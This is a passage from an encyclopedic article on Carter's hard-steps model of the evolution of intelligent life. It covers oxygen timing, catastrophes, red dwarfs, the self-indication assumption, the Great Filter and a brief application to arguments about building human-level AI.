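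Similar objections go back decades. Mills and colleagues cite P. A. Wilson's *Carter on Anthropic Principle Predictions* (1994) among the works that criticised Carter for dismissing such delays. In *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?* (1999), Livio disputed the assumption that a star's lifetime and the pace of evolution are independent. The proposal about ultraviolet light and the ozone layer comes from this paper. But in *Cosmology and Life*, Livio called Carter's argument "quite powerful and not easily refutable".

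Livio's objection, if correct, explains why the two timescales match. The oxygen record alone does not explain why Earth took nearly as long to become fit for humans as it will take to become unfit, because the Sun's lifetime does not obviously control how fast a planet's air changes. Mills and colleagues reply that Earth may have been slow and that other planets may have acquired oxygen sooner. They say nobody yet knows whether Earth's pace was fast, typical or slow.

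### Replies from the defenders of hard steps

Carter thought that the rise of oxygen resulted from a hard step or was one itself. He drew on the palaeobiologist William Schopf, who connected the later rise with sexual reproduction. Sex speeds up evolution, so it would have produced a greater variety of organisms. More of their remains would have been buried, along with carbon that would otherwise have recombined with oxygen. If this is right, measuring time from the rise of oxygen leaves out one of the improbable events.

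Mills and colleagues think that once photosynthesis began to release oxygen, oxygen levels needed only time to rise. In some models, Earth's ordinary chemical cycles raise oxygen to modern levels without any special trigger. They accept that if the rise was unlikely, there would still be hard steps, but in a geological form. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether oxygen-producing photosynthesis was itself improbable, and this is one of the steps that oxygen levels cannot date.

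Hanson answered an early version of their paper in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He grants that any one of the steps might have been delayed by the environment, but argues that this doesn't explain why the delays were about equal to each other and to the time Earth has left. The first half of this argument has the same weaknesses as the spacing test. Slow geological changes might also produce delays of similar length, even if no step was improbable. The second half is better, because hard steps give a reason for the time remaining to be similar to the earlier gaps, whereas on the environmental account the similarity is a coincidence. The similarity is weaker, however, if the biosphere has nearly 1.9 Gyr left rather than 1 Gyr.

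Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the effect of late oxygen in their model. They assumed that vertebrates could not live on land until oxygen rose 0.8 Gyr ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates reached land 0.34 Gyr ago. Fast rates became more probable, because both steps then occurred fairly soon after becoming possible. Even so, they found a probability of more than 60 per cent that the rates were slow enough to give a planet less than one chance in 10¹² of producing intelligent life.

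That number depends heavily on the prior, which gave equal weight to each power of ten and allowed enormously long waits. The late-oxygen dates could not rule out such waits, but gave no positive evidence for them. If Mills and colleagues are right that oxygen settled near modern levels only 0.42 to 0.40 Gyr ago, and if land vertebrates needed that much oxygen, then they appeared within 0.1 Gyr of having enough, which makes that step look easier still.

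### Catastrophes that undo steps

Both sides have mostly assumed that a step, once taken, is permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall dropped this assumption. In one version of their model, intelligent life needs six steps, each with an average waiting time a thousand times longer than the planet's lifetime. Until life completes the third step, random catastrophes can wipe it out, and the process has to start again.

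Observers tend to evolve where life gets from the first step to the third quickly. If catastrophes strike an average of 100 times in a planet's lifetime, the first three steps happen almost together, and the others spread out over the remaining time. If complex life is more fragile than simple life, the later steps come closer and closer together instead. Evolutionary dead ends that a lineage can never leave have a similar effect.

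Watson had argued that the first stages of life, including the genetic code, came too close together for more than one of them to be hard. In this model, all of them could be hard. So could the events of the last half-billion years that were also close together, including the spread of large animals, the move onto land and the growth of brains. But if hard steps can be evenly spaced, bunched at the start or bunched at the end, the dates of candidate steps provide little evidence of whether they were hard, unless there is separate evidence about catastrophes.

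Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall also considered whether catastrophes could replace hard steps altogether. Ćirković and colleagues had proposed that events such as gamma-ray bursts kept resetting evolution until they became rarer. But bursts mainly threaten life on land and in shallow water, so they do not explain why complex cells took so long to evolve in the sea. The fossil record also does not show brains repeatedly growing and being cut back.

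### What other planets could show

The most direct evidence that life is not extremely rare would be a second, independent origin of life on Earth, elsewhere in the solar system or on a planet of another star. Spiegel and Turner concluded that even one case would be far more convincing evidence than Earth's early fossils. Microbes on Mars that shared an ancestor with those on Earth would not count as a second origin.

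Mills and colleagues propose looking at the atmospheres of many Earth-like planets. If the origin of life is a hard step, gases produced by life should be rare. If life starts easily but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, many planets should resemble the early Earth, with life but no oxygen, and very few should have oxygen-rich air. If there are no hard steps, atmospheres resembling each stage of Earth's should be common, with the oxygen-rich ones on older planets. Signs of technology should also be common on planets that are old enough.

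Widespread oxygen on other planets would count strongly against five- and six-step lists that include photosynthesis, but it would not refute Carter. He had already described a version with only two hard steps, complex cells and humans, in which simple photosynthetic life is widespread. A lack of oxygen would also be ambiguous, because Mills and colleagues expect some planets with a different mass or composition from Earth's to gain oxygen very slowly or not at all. The comparison therefore has to use planets that started out much like Earth.

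Planets around red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars, offer another test. A typical red dwarf lasts about a trillion years, roughly a hundred times as long as the Sun. Because the chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that such planets would be between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ times as likely to produce observers, if they were otherwise as suitable as Earth. Nearly all observers would then live around red dwarfs, and it would be very surprising that humans live around the Sun. The hard-steps model therefore predicts that something makes red-dwarf planets at least 10,000 times worse for complex life. The cause could be flares, or that many of these planets may keep one side permanently facing the star. If astronomers find that such planets are mild and stable for hundreds of billions of years, that will be strong evidence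 against the model.

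## How much rarity follows from the model

If the evolution of intelligent life includes even one hard step, most planets like Earth never produce observers. Whether observers are so rare that humans are alone in the galaxy, or even in the visible universe, depends on how hard the steps were, and the dates in Earth's history provide very little evidence about that.

### Carter's estimate of success per planet

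Carter put the chance that a planet like Earth completes all its hard steps in time at roughly

p ≈ (T/t̄)ⁿ.

In Carter's first example, a single step with an intrinsic time t̄ more than 10¹⁰ times the habitable window T would be enough to make humanity's level of development unique in the galaxy. In his second, ten steps with t̄ = 100T would have a 10⁻²⁰ chance of all being completed within the window, which he thought more than enough to make that level unique in the visible universe.

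The formula leaves out a factor that Carter had derived a few lines earlier. The intrinsic time t̄ is the average time for the whole chain, which takes longer than any one of its steps. If the steps all have rate λ and can happen in any order, then t̄ = hₙ/λ, where hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Carter dropped hₙ because it is never very large. For ten steps it is 2.93, but the probability depends on its tenth power. With the factor kept, ten steps and t̄ = 100T give a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, about 40,000 times Carter's figure. Suppose the visible universe has 10²¹ stars and one in a thousand has a planet as good as Earth. Carter's figure then implies an average of 0.01 civilisations, and the corrected figure implies about 400.

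| Number of hard steps | t̄ = 10T | t̄ = 100T | t̄ = 1,000,000T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 5 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁶ |

Carter preferred one or two steps. With two steps and t̄ = 100T, intelligent life evolves on about one suitable planet in 4,500, so a galaxy with a billion such planets would produce more than 200,000 civilisations over its history. If t̄ is a million times T, there would be about one civilisation per 400 such galaxies. The date when humans appeared fits both cases equally well.

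### What a Bayesian calculation adds

Most work on the model assumes that the steps were hard and estimates how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead specified up to four steps that happen in a fixed order (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence) and estimated the average waiting time for each.

Nobody knows the waiting times for the hard steps even to an order of magnitude, so the analysis gave equal weight to every power of ten within a chosen range (a log-uniform prior). It then scored each combination of waiting times by the probability of the actual dates under that combination, divided by the probability that all the steps would finish before the habitable window closed, to correct for selection.

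Very short waits score badly, because the steps should then have happened much sooner. For very long waits, the probability of the dates and the chance of finishing shrink at the same rate, so their ratio, the score, levels off at n!/Tⁿ. An average wait of a million Gyr therefore fits the fossil record as well as one of a billion Gyr.

With three steps (life by 3.8 Gyr ago, complex cells by 1.8 Gyr ago and humans now), the dates shift the weight as follows.

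| Chance that a planet completes all three steps | Weight before the dates | Weight after the dates |
|---|---|---|
| better than 1% | 0.27 | 0.0022 |
| better than 10⁻¹² | 0.51 | 0.059 |
| better than 10⁻²⁴ | 0.84 | 0.30 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose the last two thresholds to match their rough counts of stars in the galaxy and in the observable universe. Based on these figures, humans are probably alone in both.

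The result in the first row is much more secure than those in the other two. For even a tenth of the prior's weight to fall on chances better than 1 per cent, the prior would have to exclude any average wait above about 250 Gyr. For half the weight to fall there, it would have to exclude any above 16 Gyr, which is only three times the window. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reasonably call such limits unrealistic. The result is easier to overturn with two steps, because a limit of about 60,000 Gyr is enough to leave a tenth of the weight there.

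Extreme rarity requires far longer waits. Three steps can have a combined chance below 10⁻¹² only if at least one of them takes more than about 29,000 Gyr on average, and we cannot infer from the dates that any step does. The paper's text gives 10¹⁰ Gyr as the upper limit of the prior, but its published weights must come from a higher limit. If two steps each took 10¹⁰ Gyr on average, the chance of completing both would be about 10⁻¹⁹, yet in one of the paper's two-step cases about a third of the weight is on chances below 10⁻²⁴.

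Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend long waits with an analogy from chemistry. A protein chain of 300 units has more than 10²⁸⁵ possible shapes, and a blind search for one of them would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold in seconds because evolution has selected chains that are guided towards their final shape. There was no such selection before life began, so the first step might have required a blind search. This is a good reason not to exclude immense waits, but not a reason to think them as likely as moderate ones.

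The evidence for rarity is also weaker when the dates are uncertain. In a two-step model of life and complex cells, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues let life take anywhere from no time to 0.9 Gyr, and complex cells from 0.8 to 2.8 Gyr. They then put 16 per cent weight on a better than 1 per cent chance, compared with 4 per cent when they used single dates.

A second independent occurrence of a step would be strong evidence against a very long average wait for that step, which no single date can provide. The chance of a repeat within a further period τ is 1 − e^(−τ/β), where β is the step's average waiting time. When β is much longer than τ, this is close to τ/β, so multiplying β by ten makes a repeat about ten times less probable. If the average wait were a million Gyr, the chance of a repeat within 4 Gyr would be about 4 in a million. The discovery would be evidence only about the step concerned,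 and intelligence could still be rare because of the others.

### Whether existing is evidence

The calculation assumes that the mere existence of humans is no evidence of how probable their evolution was. Some philosophers disagree. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), observers should favour each hypothesis in proportion to how many observers like themselves would exist if it were true.

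Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, use a coin toss to compare the self-sampling assumption with the self-indication assumption (SIA). If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Under the self-sampling assumption, the approach that Carter pioneered, people reason as if they were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist. Someone who has not yet seen their room number should think heads and tails equally likely. Under SIA, they should think tails a hundred times as likely, because it creates a hundred times as many people. If they then learn that their room is one of the first ten, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of heads under self-sampling and even under SIA.

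For a given number of planets, the number of civilisations is proportional to the chance of success on each planet. SIA therefore multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the same quantity that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues divide by, which cancels their correction for selection. With a single random step, this restores the 64-to-1 advantage of t̄ = T over t̄ = 100T. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ran their model with SIA and found that extremely slow rates were ruled out. Very fast rates still fit the late arrival of humans badly, so SIA favours intermediate rates, at which evolution usually takes billions of years and often succeeds.

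One advantage of SIA is that it makes no significant difference who counts as a fellow observer, whereas under self-sampling that choice can change the result. But SIA has consequences that are hard to accept. Anyone who gives any credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it, without any astronomical evidence. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that ordinary evidence makes it a trillion trillion times more probable that intelligence evolves on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ than that it evolves on most planets with life. A follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it evolves on most planets with life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues object that SIA would undermine any scientific result that implied fewer observers.

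A related objection concerns only the origin of life. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) recounts Whitmire's argument that Carter was wrong to treat life on Earth as uninformative merely because it was already known. Whitmire would instead ask how probable life on Earth would have seemed beforehand, and it would have seemed more probable if life starts easily. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) keeps this dispute separate from Carter's argument about matching timescales, though it is hard to see why they should be separate. If life on Earth is evidence that life starts easily, then by the same reasoning humans are evidence that intelligence evolves easily, and the correction for selection is lost.

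The case for extreme rarity requires both a prior that allows extremely long waits for the hard steps and a rejection of the self-indication assumption (SIA). Whether one accepts SIA can affect the conclusion more than any fossil evidence, and there is no agreed theory of observation selection to settle whether one should.

### Why the Sun is not a red dwarf

Even with SIA set aside, the long lives of red dwarfs remain a problem for the model. A planet that stayed habitable throughout its red dwarf's life would have a window about 200 times as long as Earth's, and up to 200ⁿ times the chance of completing n hard steps. The advantage stops growing once success is nearly certain. With two steps and t̄ = 100T, the red dwarf's planet would have a 90% chance of success, about 4,000 times Earth's.

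Red dwarfs are also far more common than Sun-like stars. *Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star* (2017) puts red dwarfs at about 75 per cent of the galaxy's ordinary stars and Sun-like stars at 7 per cent, with rocky planets about equally likely around both. In the two-step example, observers around red dwarfs would outnumber those around Sun-like stars by more than 40,000 to 1.

Most observers around red dwarfs would live in the distant future, since the universe is less than 14 Gyr old, so the model must explain why humans live so early as well as why they live around the Sun. If intelligence evolves quickly, the long lives of red dwarfs give them little advantage, and the model only has to account for their numbers. *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* (2021) finds that humans are roughly a 1 per cent outlier if intelligence is rare.

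In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping (2025) tested two explanations against both facts. The first was that stars below some mass never produce observers, and the second was that planets become unsuitable long before their stars die. The first explained the facts about 1,600 times better than luck did. The second alone did about 33 times worse than the first, because it explained the early date but not why we orbit a star as massive as the Sun. If planets stay suitable for at most 10 Gyr, stars below about a third of the Sun's mass probably have no observers. Kipping did not use the power law, and treated all stars above the minimum mass as equally likely hosts once they were old enough. The puzzle therefore arises even without hard steps, though hard steps make it worse.

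In *Is Life Most Likely Around Sun-like Stars?*, Lingam and Loeb (2017) considered how stellar winds erode atmospheres and how much ultraviolet light planets receive, and concluded that planets of most red dwarfs are unlikely to host life. James Webb Space Telescope observations of the two inner planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 are consistent with bare rock, but Kipping regards the data as inconclusive. A 10 Gyr limit on how long planets stay habitable would also greatly help the hard-steps model, because it would cut red dwarfs' advantage from 200ⁿ to about 2ⁿ.

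*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* finds that, with the power law included, more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 Gyr. To explain why we appeared so early, it proposes instead that expanding civilisations will soon occupy the universe and prevent later ones from arising. Kipping points out that this deadline would not explain why we orbit a star like the Sun.

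SIA would change this result too, because a universe with inhabited red dwarfs contains far more observers. Kipping concedes that a strong enough prior in favour of such a universe could outweigh the factor of 1,600.

### The Great Filter

Carter's argument needs no information about the rest of the universe. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, added the fact that nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations. He argued that at least some members of an advanced civilisation would spread from star to star and visibly alter what they used, yet all the stars around us look natural. He concluded that almost nothing gets past the obstacles between dead matter and an expanding civilisation, and he called their combined effect the Great Filter.

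Hanson thought about nine hard steps, with an average wait of about 30 Gyr each, could account for most of the rarity of intelligent life. He apparently compared that wait with the 0.3 Gyr he assigned to each step, which gives each step a chance of one in a hundred and all nine a chance of 10⁻¹⁸. But the steps can divide the window in any way, which makes success more likely. In a 5 Gyr window, nine steps averaging 30 Gyr each would all occur with a chance of about 2 × 10⁻¹³, and lowering that to 10⁻¹⁸ takes average waits of about 120 Gyr. Those waits are still short compared with the ones Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allow, so enough moderately hard steps can also make intelligent life extremely rare. Nine steps is a high estimate, however, if plants have nearly 2 Gyr left.

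We cannot tell from the empty sky where the filter lies, because civilisations like ours may be common but destroy themselves, or travel between stars may be impractical. Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that those who deny that there were any hard steps must either find some other large obstacle in the past, such as a step that a planet gets only one chance to take, or place nearly the whole filter in the future.

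Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculated how few expanding civilisations it would take to fill the universe. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and the first could start 4.5 Gyr after the Big Bang, they would have filled half the universe by now, even if only one galaxy in a million had ever produced such a civilisation. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

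Carter's mousetrap also applies here. If observers like us can arise only in places that no one has taken over, then finding ourselves in such a place is weak evidence that most places are like it. Looking at distant galaxies helps, but it can't rule out civilisations that expand almost as fast as the light that would reveal them. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* estimates that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. The limit also applies only to civilisations that expand, and there could be many quiet civilisations for each of those. However, the same paper calculates that for our galaxy to have had even one other civilisation, fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations could go on to expand.

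### A use of the model in the debate about artificial intelligence

In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom used the model to examine the argument that engineers should be able to build human-level AI because blind evolution produced intelligence. They objected that this argument ignores the observation selection effect, but the model limits how much luck recent evolution could have involved. Hard steps tend to be spread across the whole window, so at most one is likely to fall in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. If there were five hard steps and the last has just been completed, the chance that another fell in that period is only about half a per cent. Octopuses, crows and elephants also evolved considerable intelligence separately, which suggests that much of the path from simple nervous systems to clever animals was not especially improbable. Shulman and Bostrom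 concluded that the selection effect weakened the argument from evolution but did not defeat it. The question is now mainly of historical interest, because AI systems provide more direct evidence of how hard intelligence is to build.
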